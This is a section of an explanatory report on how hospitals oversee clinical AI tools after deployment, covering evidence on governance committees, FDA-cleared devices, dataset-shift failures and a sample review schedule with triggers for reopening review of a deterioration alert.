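*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which draws on 350,000 conversations with an AI coach between therapy sessions, advises professionals to look for evidence that reviewers' findings change the system, such as revised thresholds and growing agreement between automated and human evaluation. A revised threshold is fairly good evidence that someone acted on a review, but growing agreement could also mean that reviewers have stopped looking closely. The paper warns that checking every message can cause errors through fatigue.

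### How common continued oversight is

Yesil (2026) reports in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* that a review of 12 studies of clinical AI found none that described a formal mechanism for clinicians to oversee the tool after deployment, although nearly all had involved clinicians in development and testing. The article does not name the review, so readers cannot check the figure against the studies. Even if the figure is right, a study may have omitted a mechanism that the hospital had, so the figure does not establish Yesil's claim that oversight "vanishes" at launch.

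Other evidence suggests that such oversight is unusual but exists. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a working system for overseeing an AI agent in the electronic health record through clinician feedback, technical monitoring and controlled experiments. When monitoring finds a problem, engineers change the agent and measure the effect in a new experiment. According to the paper, real examples of governing AI after deployment are rare. Its evidence comes from the people who built the system, and good engineering feedback does not determine who outside the team could demand a review.

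Committees appear to be more common than this kind of monitoring, and most of the US research sites that Idnay and colleagues surveyed had a committee. But a committee may approve a tool and never review it again. It also cannot schedule reviews for tools it does not know about, so a hospital needs an inventory that lists each tool, its version, where staff use it and who is accountable for it.

Approval by a regulator is a poor substitute for evaluation in the hospital. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and publications for every AI device the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on patient outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Hospitals may have run evaluations without registering or publishing them, but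 these would not help anyone else decide whether to use the device.

A model that performs well at one hospital may not perform well at another. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the sepsis model's performance varied by hospital across more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between 2020 and 2022. This is a good reason to repeat the main accuracy checks locally. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, treats how bad the results must be before a hospital acts as an open question, and calls for research to establish which measures should trigger action.

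### Changes that can break a working tool

Scheduled checks can miss a sudden fault. In *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues list changes that have made models fail or could do so. A model that predicted deaths in intensive care suddenly got worse when the hospital changed its data software, because the new software recorded the same measurements slightly differently. A hip fracture detector relied on which type of X-ray scanner was used. Marks from a surgical pen changed the specificity of a skin cancer detector by up to 40%.

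A model can also depend on staff habits. Finlayson and colleagues cite a study in which the time a laboratory test was ordered was more useful for prediction than the result for up to 86% of tests. If a hospital began ordering such a test routinely for everyone, the risk scores could rise even though no patient had become sicker.

A governance committee monitors the model's accuracy and asks the IT department to flag changes in advance. Frontline staff report outputs that have stopped making sense, or small unannounced changes in practice. The committee can then have the model retrained or switch it off temporarily.

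### A sample review schedule

For a deterioration alert like Stanford's, a hospital could start with this schedule and adjust the intervals to its own number of cases.

| When | Who | What they check | What they may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every shift | Nurse in charge | Unanswered alerts and technical faults | Ask the named person on duty to suspend the alert |
| Every week | Deploying team | Share of patients with an alert, review times and overrides | Correct faults and warn the clinical lead |
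| Every month | Clinical lead and safety office | Missed cases, complaints, and samples of accepted outputs and patients below the threshold | Restrict the alert to certain wards or groups |
| Every three months | AI committee, with patient and nurse members | Trends, subgroup results and staff time for reviews | Change the threshold or suspend the alert |
| Every year | AI committee and an independent reviewer | Whether the benefits, values and contract terms still justify the alert | Renew, restrict or withdraw it |

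Some events should reopen the rule without waiting for the next date:

- a new version of the model or of the health record software
- a new scanner, monitor or laboratory test that supplies its data
- use on a new ward or for a new group of patients
- an outbreak, or another sudden change in who is in hospital
- a new treatment, guideline or routine set of tests
- a cut in the staff who review its output
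- a death or serious injury in which the alert may have played a part
- a cluster of similar complaints or overrides
- a request from the named outsider under the agreed trigger.

The rule should also state what happens while a review is open. After a planned change, the alert could run silently until the committee has compared its new output with the old. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026), a proposal for introducing medical AI in stages, says that success in a silent test does not by itself justify live use. It calls for acceptance criteria, named clinical and technical owners, and a record of unresolved risks at each step. If the hospital has suspended the alert after a death, nurses could calculate the NEWS score by hand during the review.
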